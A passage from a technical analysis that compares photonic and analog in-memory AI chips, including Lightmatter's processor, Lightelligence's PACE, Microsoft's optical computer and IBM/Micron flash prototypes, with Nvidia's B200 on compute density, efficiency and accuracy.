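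The component estimate for a 128 by 128 core at 1 GHz, with 2,500 µm² cells and converters at the edge, was 0.4 TOPS/mm². The real core achieves less than a quarter of that. Each weight takes up 21,300 µm² of photonic chip, compared with the 710 µm² needed to match a B200 at this clock speed.

Even this density leaves out the control chips. Lightmatter says the package contains 50 billion transistors. If most of them are in the control chips, those chips would cover roughly 1,400 mm² at 35 million transistors per square millimetre, near the maximum for a 12 nm process. The density over all the silicon would then be about 0.05 TOPS/mm². At 28 nm, with about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, the same circuits would need about 3,800 mm², more than twice the silicon in a B200.

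The transistor count also shows that the optics replace little digital circuitry. A B200 delivers about 22 TOPS per billion transistors at 8 bits, compared with 2.6 for Lightmatter's processor. Both figures include transistors for memory and control. An accelerator that needs eight times as many transistors for the same arithmetic can't easily make up for an older process.

The two chips are much closer in energy use per operation. Lightmatter's uses 2.7 times as much as the B200 at 8 bits and 1.4 times as much at 16 bits. The gap would widen slightly if the 78 W excludes the laser's electricity. At a laser efficiency of 9 to 20%, producing 1.6 W of light takes 8 to 18 W, which would lower the processor's efficiency to 1.4 or 1.5 TOPS/W.

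Mario Chemnitz, a professor of photonics at the University of Jena, was more favourable. He told heise that Lightmatter's processor is three times as fast as Nvidia's older A100 and comparable to the H100. The published throughput doesn't support this. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) cites 3,958 TOPS with sparsity for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, about 15 times Lightmatter's. Chemnitz may have meant a different measure, such as latency. He also said that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough about the system for a conclusive assessment.

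US export rules may not control the processor because its performance density is low. If the 16-bit label is accurate, its total processing performance is 2 × 65.5 × 16, or about 2,100. At that level, a data-centre chip is controlled only if its performance density is at least 3.2, counting only the area of chips with non-planar transistors. If the 12 nm control chips cover 1,400 mm², the density is 1.5 and the processor falls below that threshold. It would be controlled if they covered less than about 650 mm².

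### Why a 128 by 128 core works

The 4 by 4 limit applies mainly to circuits in which light passes through many devices in a row. In a 128-channel mesh, light would lose 26 to 64 dB in the MZIs alone, at 0.2 to 0.5 dB per MZI. In Lightmatter's core, each copy of an input passes through one modulator and a series of splitters before it reaches a detector, so device losses don't build up in the same way.

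Splitting a beam 128 ways still weakens it by 21 dB, more than the 15 to 20 dB budget that Jahannia's group assume. But each output also collects light from 128 inputs. If the 1.6 W is spread evenly over the 512 inputs of the four cores, each input gets about 3.1 mW and each detector at most 24 µW. The 128 detectors that feed one output together receive up to 3.1 mW. By the formula that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's group use, the signal is about four times as strong as a 1 GHz receiver needs, which leaves about 6 dB for losses in the couplers, modulators and waveguides.

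Researchers have also built meshes larger than 4 by 4, though with poor density. *Hardware-aware Lightweight Photonic Spiking Neural Network for Pattern Classification* (2025) reports a simplified 16 by 16 mesh that occupies 19.55 mm² and has a measured insertion loss of about 13 dB. It has only 152 phase shifters for 256 weights, so it can't represent every possible matrix. Even at 1 GHz, it would reach only 0.026 TOPS/mm², and its heaters, which use 2.28 W, would limit it to 0.22 TOPS/W before counting converter power.

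Lightmatter's design avoids the mesh but needs many converters. Each core has 16,384 weight DACs, one per weight, in addition to the DACs and ADCs at its edges. Lightmatter also had to stabilise each of roughly a million photonic components, about 15 per weight, with dedicated mixed-signal circuits. How the chip's area divides between these parts is unclear, but *LightMat-HP* (2026) gives an idea of the proportions. In its system, which multiplies with light and can vary its precision, DACs and ADCs take up 56% of the total area of 1,184 mm² and modulators another 29%.

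The new chip is denser than its predecessor, Mars, even though it holds its weights in electronics. It uses 21,300 µm² per weight, compared with about 36,600 µm² in Mars, which used 150 mm² for a 64 by 64 core. Most of the area in both designs lies outside the optical multiplier.

### Would a 512 by 512 core fit on one chip?

Lightmatter's team told Dumé that the architecture could scale to 512 by 512 computing units on a single die. A core that size would have 16 times as many weights as a present one. If each weight took up as much area as it does now, the core would cover about 5,600 mm², or six and a half times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

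For a 512 by 512 array to fit within one 858 mm² exposure, each weight would have to take up less than 3,300 µm², including its share of the converters. An array of Mars's 2,500 µm² cells would cover 655 mm², and the parts at the ends of its 512 channels, at 0.33 mm² each, would add 169 mm². The total of 824 mm² would just fit, but would leave almost no room for wiring, stabilising circuits or memory. The Mars chip was almost 15 times as large as its cells combined.

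Optical loss is a smaller obstacle. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's group calculate that the laser power for a core that broadcasts its inputs grows with *N*^1.5, where *N* is the core's width, so a core four times as wide needs eight times as much light for 16 times as many MACs. One core now uses about 0.4 W of light and would need about 3.2 W at four times its width.

Even if the core fitted, it would perform 524 TOPS on 858 mm², or 0.61 TOPS/mm², less than a quarter of the B200's density. Lightmatter also suggests raising density by sending several colours through the same optics. But the detectors in this design come before the weights, and each detector adds all the colours together. To keep the colours separate, each would probably need its own detector and weight circuit, so most of the area would grow with the number of colours.

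### Lightelligence's PACE

PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) is closer to what a manufacturer limited to mature nodes could make, because its control chip uses a 28 nm process. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 16,000 photonic components, a clock of up to 1 GHz and a latency of 3 ns per cycle. Solder bumps connect the photonic and electronic chips face to face.

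PACE does keep its weights in the optics, in a 64 by 64 array of modulators. It avoids a cascade because each beam passes only one weight on its way to a detector. The design is incoherent, meaning it adds the brightness of the beams and doesn't need them to interfere. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) attributes this choice to precision control, easier changes to the matrix and resistance to noise. The company's founder, Yichen Shen, had published a well-known interferometer design in 2017, so both companies started with meshes and moved away from them.

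PACE was built to solve Ising problems, not to run large neural networks. Solving an Ising problem means assigning +1 or −1 to each of a set of linked variables to minimize the total energy of the links, and many logistics problems can be written this way. PACE encodes the current assignment as 64 light beams, each either on or off, and multiplies it by the matrix of links. Electronics compare each result with an 8-bit threshold to produce the next assignment. The loop repeats until the values settle, and a controlled amount of noise helps it escape poor solutions.

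Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems, while Liu and colleagues put the advantage over commercial GPUs at two orders of magnitude. Five nanoseconds is less than two of PACE's 3 ns cycles, so it is more likely the time for one step than for a complete solution. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes tests on small problems, with 63 and 64 variables. It also gives the optical core's delay as 150 picoseconds, so about 95% of each cycle is spent in the electronics.

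PACE is small for a general matrix multiplier. With 4,096 weights running at 1 GHz, it performs 4.1 trillion MACs per second, or 8.2 TOPS, but only on 1-bit inputs. Feeding in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time would cut this to about 1 TOPS. In its intended task, each input depends on the previous output, so the chip completes one matrix-vector product every 3 ns and reaches 2.7 TOPS. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, which depends on lookup tables for the DACs and a thermoelectric cooler that keeps the temperature constant.

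Lightelligence doesn't list PACE's area or power on its product page, and claims only that its energy efficiency is comparable to an electronic chip's. Based on typical component sizes, the parts at the ends of 64 channels would take up roughly 21 mm² and the weights, at 900 to 2,000 µm² each, another 4 to 8 mm². The density would be about 0.3 TOPS/mm² with 1-bit inputs and 0.04 with 8-bit inputs. The same method overestimated the density of Lightmatter's core by a factor of four, so PACE's real density is probably lower.

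### Newer processors

Lightelligence released a larger card, PACE 2 (also called Tianshu), in March 2025. According to Lightelligence's *PACE 2*, the card has a 128 by 128 optical matrix, more than 40,000 photonic devices and a 1 GHz clock, and its optics deliver 32 TOPS. These figures are consistent if a MAC counts as two operations. The optical core accepts 4-bit inputs, so 8-bit inputs would halve its throughput.

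The card also has a conventional digital unit that provides another 32 TOPS, as much as the optics. Lightelligence says the card has run complex commercial models and beaten GPUs on latency in certain algorithms, but its specifications don't include power or chip area. Without them, it is unclear whether the optical half uses less silicon or energy than the digital half.

Meyer's group, based mainly at the University of Heidelberg, built a smaller processor that does the weighting and the adding with light. Its 9 by 3 core was made on a commercial silicon-photonics line and sits in a standard server rack. It performs 27 billion MACs per second at a projected 2.5 W, or 0.022 TOPS/W, about 1/200 the efficiency of a B200. Most of the power goes to converters and amplifiers, so a larger core would be more efficient.

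Noise in the Heidelberg processor gave a single product an average error of 19%. Averaging four repeated runs lowered this to 11% but cut throughput by a factor of four. In this slower mode the processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. Loading a new set of weights took 62 milliseconds, mainly because of the control electronics.

Small interferometer meshes have also improved. *LightIN* describes a programmable mesh of 40 cells that multiplies by 4×4 matrices at 1.92 TOPS, with about 6.2 bits of accuracy. The mesh uses 1.875 picojoules per MAC, about four times as much as a B200.

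| Processor | Matrix size | Peak throughput | Precision | Units to match one B200's 4,500 TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Four of 128 by 128 | 131 TOPS | 16-bit block format | 34 |
| PACE 2, optics only (company claim) | 128 by 128 | 32 TOPS | 4-bit inputs | 141 |
| PACE | 64 by 64 | 8.2 TOPS | 1-bit inputs | 549 |
| *LightIN* | 4 by 4 | 1.92 TOPS | 6.2-bit results | 2,300 |
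| Meyer and colleagues | 9 by 3 | 0.054 TOPS | 11–19% error | 83,000 |

The last column ignores precision, so it flatters the chips with low-precision inputs. PACE would need eight times as many units for 8-bit inputs.

Hamerly's *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* reports a still larger array, 256 by 256, from the start-up Opticore. The array relies on streaming the weights through the chip over time.

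Lightmatter has put its commercial effort into moving data. Its *Building What Comes Next* lists production hardware for optical links among the company's 2025 achievements and lists the processor as a published paper. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that Lightmatter's recent products are overwhelmingly for interconnects. The main product, Passage M1000, carries 114 terabits per second between chips that do their arithmetic electronically.

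## Measured optical chips that reuse their devices by wavelength, time or free space

A large optical device can still reach a high compute density if it handles many signals at once. For example, a lithium niobate modulator that covers 8 mm² and handles one signal at 10 GHz delivers 0.0025 TOPS/mm². It would have to handle 1,120 signals in every cycle to match the B200's 2.8 TOPS/mm².

Optical signals can share hardware if they differ in colour, arrive at different times or spread through open space. For example, signals of different colours can share a waveguide without disturbing each other much. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that the number of components per square centimetre is a poor guide to a photonic chip's throughput.

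Channels that share a core still need their own modulators, detectors and converters. An *N* by *N* core carrying *W* colours, each with its own inputs, performs *WN*² MACs per cycle but needs *WN* sets of these parts, so each set serves only *N* MACs per cycle regardless of *W*. At 10 GHz, one set takes up about 0.46 mm², using the component areas that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's group assumes. The density therefore can't exceed 5.6 TOPS/mm² for a 128 by 128 core or 0.22 TOPS/mm² for a 5 by 5 core, even if the core itself took up no space.

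### Many colours in one core

In wavelength multiplexing, a filter separates the colours of a light source and a modulator writes data onto each one. The colours then travel through the core together, and more filters separate them again before the detectors. Large numbers of colours often come from a microcomb, a tiny resonator that turns one laser's light into many evenly spaced colours.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel optical computing capable of 100-wavelength multiplexing*, used a microcomb to send more than 100 colours through one MZI mesh. The mesh is 5 by 5 and performs up to 2,500 operations per cycle, according to Future Timeline (2025). These operations are MACs, because 100 colours times 25 weights is 2,500. The chip would need a 900 GHz clock to match one B200.

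The researchers, most of them in Shanghai, claim a hundredfold increase in computing power without a larger chip. This claim holds for the mesh but not for the parts at its ends. CGTN (2025) suggests using the technology in communication networks and drone swarms, which have little data but need fast answers.

The mesh also applies a different matrix to each wavelength. A phase shifter set to half a wavelength at 1,550 nm is off by about 0.04 radians at 1,570 nm, because the same delay is a smaller fraction of a longer wave. That is five times the error an 8-bit result allows, and the errors add up along the light's path, which can include 9 phase shifters in a 5-channel mesh and 255 in a 128-channel one.

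Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Dispersion-Aware Modeling Framework for Parallel Optical Computing*, correct for this by computing with the mesh set for two different wavelengths and interpolating between the results. Over a 40 nm band, this reduced the error from 22% to 3.9% of the size of the whole output, equivalent to about 5 bits of precision. Their formula requires two runs or a second mesh for each result, which halves the throughput per unit area of the mesh.

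The width of the band limits the total data rate. A 40 nm band around 1,550 nm spans about 5 terahertz, which leaves 50 GHz for each of 100 colours. A signal much faster than that spills into neighbouring colours (crosstalk), so using more colours in the same band means running each one more slowly.

Light can also carry separate signals in its polarization and in its modes, the patterns in which it fills a waveguide. *192-dimensional wavelength-/mode-/polarization-multiplexed photonic architecture for highly parallel optical computing* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines both with wavelength. A later processor by Yu, Wan and colleagues from the Shanghai group instead spreads the wavelengths over several cores, so it can run different operations at once.

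Some multiplexed chips have very high reported densities. The review *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* lists a silicon chip that uses three modes and several wavelengths at 1.37 TOPS/mm², and a single microring at 34.04 TOPS/mm². *High-integrated photonic tensor core utilizing high-dimensional lightwave and microwave multidomain multiplexing* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the microring, which runs at 30.67 billion symbols a second and recognised 96.4% of handwritten digits.

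But the ring is passive, and the lasers set its weights by changing their wavelengths. For a 3 by 3 image filter, the ring would perform 0.55 TOPS, which implies an area of only 0.016 mm² at the reported density. Including a single set of modulators, detectors and converters, which is almost 30 times as large, would lower the density to about 1.2 TOPS/mm². Chips of this class also have low total throughput. *Microcomb-enabled parallel self-calibration optical convolution streaming processor* reports 4 TOPS at 50 billion symbols a second and calls this the highest for integrated optical convolution hardware.

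### Streaming the weights through a modulator

Time multiplexing uses one fast modulator that receives the weights one after another, instead of a separate device for each weight. The detector adds up the products by collecting charge over many time steps, and an ADC reads the total once at the end. Both matrices stream in as data, so this approach suits attention.

*Hypermultiplexed Integrated-Photonics-based Tensor Optical Processor* (Ou, Xue and colleagues, 2024) combines time, wavelength and space in one system. Seven small lasers, each a different colour, encode seven rows of inputs as changes in brightness. The combined beam splits seven ways, and each copy passes through a lithium niobate modulator that multiplies all seven colours by the same stream of weights. Filters then separate the colours for 49 receivers, each of which adds up the products for one entry of the output matrix.

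The system encodes data with *N* lasers and *N* modulators and performs *N*² MACs per time step. A 1,000 by 1,000 version would need 2,000 of these devices, compared with a million in a core that holds one weight per device, but it would still need a million receivers.

Integration also reduces the light and the converter speed the system needs. At 10 billion samples a second (10 GS/s), a 784-pixel image takes 78.4 nanoseconds, so each receiver produces only about 13 million results a second. The kind of ADC used in analog memory arrays could easily handle that rate.

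The reported throughput of 0.98 TOPS is a calculation for all 49 combinations at 10 GS/s, because the researchers didn't have enough high-speed drivers to run them together. At 10 GS/s they drove one laser and one modulator, which comes to 0.02 TOPS. In the multi-channel tests they drove two lasers and two modulators at 0.1 GS/s, or 0.0008 TOPS, and moved the probes from channel to channel to collect the rest of the data. The efficiency of 40 TOPS/W is also a projection, based partly on the energy use of existing electronics.

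The error of a single product was 2.9% at 10 GS/s, which the researchers equate to 5 to 6 bits. Using a network with 405,000 weights, the system recognised 93.1% of handwritten letters, compared with 93.4% for the same network on a computer. It recognised 91.8% of clothing images, compared with 94.3% on a computer.

Most of the system was outside the lithium niobate chip. Optical fibres connected the lasers, splitters and filters, and the detectors and signal generators were laboratory instruments. Fuller integration is still a goal for this material. *Integrated lithium niobate photonic computing circuit* (2024) presents a core that combines lasers, detectors and modulators, but as a vision. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* (Lin, Shastri and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller core with a throughput of 0.12 TOPS.

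### Density with the other parts included

Ou and colleagues calculate a density of 0.0175 TOPS/mm² from the area of the modulators alone. They project 10 TOPS/mm² for a 1,000 by 1,000 system with modulators a quarter of the size. Adding the other parts gives:

| | 7 by 7 system | Projected 1,000 by 1,000 system |
|---|---|---|
| Modulators | 56 mm² | 2,000 mm² |
| Lasers | 0.4 mm² | 60 mm² |
| DACs and drivers | 6.4 mm² | 920 mm² |
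| Filters, detectors and integrators | 0.1 mm² | 2,500 mm² |
| ADCs | 0.02 mm² | 360 mm² |
| Total | 63 mm² | 5,840 mm² |
| Throughput | 0.98 TOPS | 20,000 TOPS |
| Compute density | 0.016 TOPS/mm² | 3.4 TOPS/mm² |

The modulator and laser areas come from the researchers. The DAC and driver row uses 0.46 mm² for every laser and modulator, which is probably too high because it covers a whole channel. The receiver row assumes 2,500 µm² for each filter, detector pair and integrator. The ADC row assumes shared 8-bit converters like the one Xiao and colleagues list for memory arrays.

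The extra parts hardly affect the density of the 7 by 7 system because its modulators are so large. Even at its calculated throughput, its density is less than 1/170 of the B200's. In the projected system, the extra parts take up almost two-thirds of the area and lower the density to near the B200's, before counting memory and control logic.

Two other assumptions make the projection more favourable. The researchers propose using lasers between 1.3 and 2.0 µm to provide 1,000 colours, but this range fits only about 800 at the 100 GHz spacing of their experiment. They also suggest storing the weights in a memory chip bonded to the optics. The area of one 8 mm² modulator would hold 47 million 8-bit weights with 5 nm memory cells, but only about 8 million with the 0.13 µm² cells of a 28 nm process.

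Three of the researchers co-founded Opticore, the start-up behind the 256 by 256 array that also streams its weights.

### Matrices in open space

A free-space processor sends light through lenses instead of waveguides. One lens spreads the light from each source along a row of a flat modulator array, where each patch represents a weight. A second lens gathers each column onto a detector, which adds up the products. *N* sources and *N* detectors are enough for *N*² weights, and the connections take up volume instead of chip area. However, the lenses have to stay aligned and need much more depth than a chip.

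*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine of this kind built at Microsoft. It has 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, 16 detectors per optical path and two liquid-crystal modulator arrays, one for positive weights and one for negative. After each matrix product, analog electronics apply a simple function to the result and feed the output back to the diodes. Each pass through this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the loop repeats until the values settle, so the machine needs an ADC only for the final result.

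The machine runs equilibrium models, which are neural networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing. The repetition helps suppress noise because each pass pulls the values back towards the same answer. The machine handles 256 weights at 9-bit precision in one run, or 4,096 by running 16 separate models in turn. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its labels matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images.

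A digital computer did most of the arithmetic in these tests. It used 12,704 MACs per image, first to reduce the 784 pixels to 16 numbers and later to turn the machine's 16 outputs into 10 scores. The optical part performed about nine passes of 256 MACs, or 2,304. The values settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled them for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

Kalinin and colleagues project an efficiency of 500 TOPS/W for a much larger machine:

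| | Measured machine | Projected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 256 | 100 million |
| Modulator pixels per weight | 120 | 1 |
| Time per matrix product | 20 ns | 0.5 ns |
| Throughput | 0.026 TOPS | 400,000 TOPS |

The projected machine would use 800 W and consist of 25 optical modules, each about 4 cm across. The figure of 25 modules assumes that one module can handle both positive and negative weights, which takes two modulator arrays today. The diodes in the present machine have a bandwidth of 200 MHz, a tenth of what the projected machine would need.

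The efficiency comparison also depends on the type of network. An equilibrium model needs about nine passes, while an ordinary network of the same size needs one. If the ordinary network did the task equally well, the projected efficiency would be equivalent to about 56 TOPS/W. That is still 12 times the B200's 4.5 TOPS/W, but far below the hundredfold advantage over GPUs that the researchers claim.

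The liquid crystals also limit the machine because they typically take around a millisecond to change. The projected machine could process 2 million vectors in that time, so it would have to use each set of weights for 18 million vectors to spend 90% of its time computing. In practice, it would need enough modules to hold the whole model, and Kalinin and colleagues expect to need up to 1,000 for 2 billion weights. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, the Microsoft team says the machine is not a general-purpose computer.

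*Direct tensor processing with coherent light* (Zhang, Liu and Yang, 2025) describes a prototype that multiplies two whole matrices in a single pass of light. Its results agreed closely with a GPU's, but the evidence that the method could outperform other optical computers is theoretical.

Metasurfaces could make the modulator array much smaller. A metasurface is a flat layer of structures smaller than the wavelength of light, each of which changes the light that hits it. If each weight took up a 5 µm square, a million weights would fit on 25 mm². At 1 GHz, this array would perform 2,000 TOPS, but the converters and other parts for its 1,000 channels would need about 330 mm², so the overall density would be 5.6 TOPS/mm². The weights would take up only 7% of the total area, so shrinking them further would hardly increase the density.

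The start-up Neurophos, in Texas, is developing processors based on metasurfaces, and Lumai, a start-up in Oxford, is developing processors based on lenses. Any throughput they project has to account for the same converters and for the time needed to change the weights.

### LightGen and the comparison with GPUs

A diffractive chip uses the spreading of light to connect its layers. Each layer has tiny structures that change the phase of the light passing through them, and light from each structure reaches many structures in the next layer. The connections therefore need no wires or separate devices, and passive structures use no power.

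*All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a chip called LightGen with millions of photonic neurons. It generated images and three-dimensional scenes, removed noise and changed the style of pictures. It keeps a compressed version of the image in optical form, so the network can change the size of its layers without converting the signal to electronics. Its measured end-to-end speed and energy efficiency were more than 100 times those of leading electronic chips.

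The anonymous website Techdatorom gives more detailed figures. Its article *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* (2025) lists an area of 136.5 mm², a throughput of 35,700 TOPS and an efficiency of 664 TOPS/W. If these figures are correct, LightGen has a density of 262 TOPS/mm², 93 times the B200's. The article compares LightGen with the A100, which is two GPU generations older than the B200 and reaches 624 TOPS at 8 bits.

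A diffractive chip's throughput depends heavily on how operations are counted. If a million structures in one layer each send light to a million in the next, there are a trillion connections. Counting each as a MAC, or two operations, gives 2 trillion operations. But each structure has only about one adjustable phase, so the layer has about a million free parameters. A GPU can calculate the same spreading of light with fast Fourier transforms in roughly 200 million operations, 10,000 times fewer. If LightGen's throughput counts every connection, it can't be compared with a GPU's.

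The measured speed avoids this problem but applies only to the tasks and networks tested. A GPU leaves most of its multipliers idle when it runs a small network on one image at a time, whereas an optical chip designed for that network uses all its hardware. A digital chip built for the same fixed network would be a fairer comparison. The speed ratio also doesn't reflect a GPU's ability to run any model, which users pay for.

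TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators* notes that neither LightGen nor ACCEL, an earlier Tsinghua University chip that combines optics with analog electronics, is designed to train large models or run arbitrary software. ACCEL is made on an older process and has a theoretical throughput in the petaflops, but only for predefined operations in tasks such as image recognition.

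Language models are harder to run on chips of this kind because they have billions of independent weights and use attention. An etched pattern has roughly one parameter per structure, so it would need billions of structures to hold the weights, and it can't hold the matrices that attention computes as the model runs. A new version of the model would also need a new chip.

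## Measured analog memory chips

Analog memory chips, like etched optical chips, have difficulty with language models because they need physical devices for every weight. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, point out that programming the cells is slow and power-hungry and that the cells endure a limited number of writes. Rewriting them during use is therefore impractical, and every weight has to be in place before the chip starts work. This makes the number of weights per square millimetre important as well as the compute density.

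### Flash memory with a computing die on top

3D NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, stacks its cells in layers called tiers, so dozens of cells share the same spot on the wafer. Each cell is a transistor whose conductance depends on how much electric charge it has trapped.

In November 2026, a team from IBM and the memory maker Micron reported a prototype that multiplies matrices in flash memory cells. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes how the team bonded a logic die, made on a 14 nm process, to a flash wafer through copper pads a few micrometres wide. The wafer holds the weights, and the logic die holds the input drivers and converters.

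The prototype has four arrays, or tiles, each with 1,024 row wires and 512 column wires per tier. To compute, the logic die selects one tier, drives the rows with the inputs and measures the current in each column with a separate ADC (2,048 in total). The other tiers are idle during this time.

Each weight takes up four cells, where two rows cross two columns. A positive input drives the first row and a negative input the second. Two of the four cells are set to one of 16 conductance levels to represent the weight, and the other two conduct as little as possible. Which pair conducts determines the weight's sign, because the chip subtracts the second column's current from the first's. A tile therefore holds 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights per tier, and four tiles with 48 tiers hold 25 million. The paper gives this as 24 million because it counts a million as 1,048,576.

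The ADCs work as oscillators. The column's current fills a small capacitor, then switches to a second one while the first empties, and a counter records each filling. A larger current gives a higher count in the same time. The logic die feeds in an 8-bit input as a series of slices. It gives each slice less weight than the one before by shortening it, lowering its voltage or adding its counts to a lower digit of the counter. At the end of a slice, one capacitor is usually partly full. Discarding that charge loses a fraction of a count, and keeping it for the next slice clearly reduced the error.

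### Speed and accuracy of the flash chip

The four tiles complete 524,288 MACs in 360 nanoseconds, the time one matrix product takes. Their throughput is 2.9 TOPS, at an efficiency of 4.2 TOPS/W. Narayanan and colleagues divide the throughput by 5 mm² to get 0.58 TOPS/mm², about a fifth of the B200's density.

The team estimates that the converters, drivers, buffers and control circuits need 5 mm². The test chip is larger because the team reused existing circuits and connection pads. The flash cells cover about 0.25 mm², so the electronics take up about 20 times as much area as the memory. Each ADC, with its share of the other circuits, occupies about 2,400 µm². The 8-bit ADC that Xiao and colleagues list for memory arrays is about as large but makes 25 times as many conversions per second.

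The standard deviation of the error was 4.1% of the largest output. An exact digital multiplier with 8-bit inputs and weights between 3 and 4 bits would have about the same error. The researchers measured this on artificial data in which 90% of the inputs and half of the weights were zero, so the error could be different for a layer with mostly non-zero inputs.

They also programmed an image classifier with 11 million weights into the flash. The chip did the matrix products and a computer did everything else. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 95.96% accuracy, compared with 96.39% entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it reached 76.57%, compared with 79.8%. The gap widened from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points on the harder task, and language models are harder to run accurately than either of these image tasks.

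### Dense storage and dense computing

Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with four earlier analog ones:

| Chip | Logic process | Weights per mm² | TOPS/mm² | TOPS/W | Error of a matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 3D NAND flash | 14 nm | 4.8 million | 0.58 | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| IBM, phase-change, 34 tiles | 14 nm | 66,000 | 0.53 | 20 | 7.4% |
| IBM, phase-change, 64 tiles | 14 nm | 28,000 | 1.55 | 9.76 | 2.7% |
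| Resistive memory | 65 nm | 3,900 | 0.014 | 20.7 | about 7% |
| Mythic, NOR flash | 40 nm | 410,000 | 0.087 | 5.2 | not specified |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 4NP | – | 2.8 | 4.5 | – |

None of the analog chips matches the compute density of the B200 or of a digital in-memory circuit in the same comparison, which reaches 1.69 TOPS/mm². The errors depend on the data each team used, so they are only roughly comparable.

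The flash chip stores about 75 times as many weights per square millimetre as the 34-tile phase-change chip, but its compute density is almost the same. All 48 tiers of the flash chip share one set of converters, so only 1/48 of the weights can compute at a time. Each flash weight can take part in at most 58,000 products a second, compared with 3.9 million for a weight in the 34-tile chip. A language model uses each of its weights about once per token (a word or part of a word), so one copy of a model stored in this flash could process at most 58,000 tokens a second across all users.

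Adding tiers would increase the storage but leave the compute density unchanged. To match the B200, the circuits on the logic die would have to shrink from 5 mm² to about 1 mm². Narayanan and colleagues plan to replace the large buffers and the programmable controller with simpler circuits and to remove unneeded functions from the ADCs, but they don't estimate the savings.

The 34-tile chip has the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It normally uses four phase-change cells per weight and holds 8.9 million weights. With two cells per weight it holds 17.8 million, but it has to read the two halves one after the other, so its throughput doesn't rise.

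The NOR flash chip can compute on all its tiles at once, but it is slow because each product takes 9.6 microseconds, 27 times as long as in the 3D NAND chip.

### One chip, three areas and two speeds

The reported density of IBM's 64-tile chip varies about fourfold depending on what is counted. The table lists 1.55 TOPS/mm², while IBM Research gives 400 billion operations per second per mm², or 0.40 TOPS/mm². Both sources describe 64 tiles of 256 by 256 weights and an accuracy of 92.81% on CIFAR-10, so the two figures are for the same chip.

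The difference comes from how the chip reads its cells. It can read positive and negative products together in one phase, which takes 133 nanoseconds (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022, *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*). This is less accurate because phase-change cells conduct slightly differently in each direction. The chip can instead read the four combinations of signs separately, always with the same polarity, which takes 520 nanoseconds.

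Le Gallo and colleagues measured all their reported accuracies in the chip's slower mode, so the comparison table lists its speed in the faster mode beside an accuracy from the slower one. The chip reached its 2.7% error at 0.40 TOPS/mm² and 2.48 TOPS/W. At that setting it is less energy-efficient than a B200.

Both densities also cover only the arrays with their converters, 0.635 mm² in each tile. The rest of the tile contains digital processing and communication circuits, and the chip has further area for shared processing units, wiring and contact pads:

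| Area counted | Size | TOPS/mm², one phase | TOPS/mm², four phases | Weights per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays with converters | 40.6 mm² | 1.55 | 0.40 | 103,000 |
| Complete tiles | 89 mm² | 0.71 | 0.18 | 47,000 |
| Whole chip | 144 mm² | 0.44 | 0.11 | 29,000 |

Over its whole area, at the speed that gave the published accuracy, IBM's chip has 1/25 of the B200's throughput density. The comparison table's 28,000 weights per square millimetre is a whole-chip figure, but its 1.55 TOPS/mm² is not. Le Gallo's group and IBM Research both claim that the chip has more than 15 times the density of earlier multi-core chips with resistive memory. That ratio is inflated because it compares the 1.55 TOPS/mm² with whole-chip densities for the earlier chips. Measured over its whole area, IBM's chip is about four times as dense as the best of them.

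The chip's efficiency also falls when the digital work is included. For one layer of an image network spread over eight tiles, the matrix product uses about 0.5 microjoules in the accurate mode, but the whole layer uses 1.51, which gives 0.6 TOPS/W. The figure for a language-processing network is 0.8 TOPS/W. The B200 is also less efficient on real workloads. Le Gallo and colleagues expect that using 8-bit digital circuits instead of 16-bit ones would shorten the delay. The chip wasn't yet a complete accelerator, because a circuit board outside it carried the data from one layer to the next.

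### From a tile to a system

Ambrogio and colleagues tested the 34-tile chip on a much larger network, which transcribes speech and has 45 million weights. One chip could not hold it, so they programmed the weights into five chips and ran them in turn, saving the outputs of each as inputs for the next. The network got 9.3% of the words wrong, compared with 7.5% in software and the industry benchmark's limit of 8.4% for software equivalence.

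A single tile reaches 20 TOPS/W, the figure in the comparison table, but the best of the five chips reaches only 12.4 TOPS/W because of communication and unused tiles. The researchers estimate 6.9 TOPS/W for a complete system, including digital circuits that the chip lacks. That is about 1.5 times the B200's peak, though the analog system's arithmetic is less accurate.

This estimate also depends on the kind of network. The tiles send each other results as the lengths of electrical pulses, which avoids most conversions to digital form. Ambrogio and colleagues note that attention needs those conversions, so a language model built on attention would probably run less efficiently.

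Drift in phase-change cells adds to the errors because each cell's conductance falls at a slightly different rate. After a week without reprogramming, the five chips' error rate on the same speech had risen by 0.4 percentage points.

### Chips on older processes

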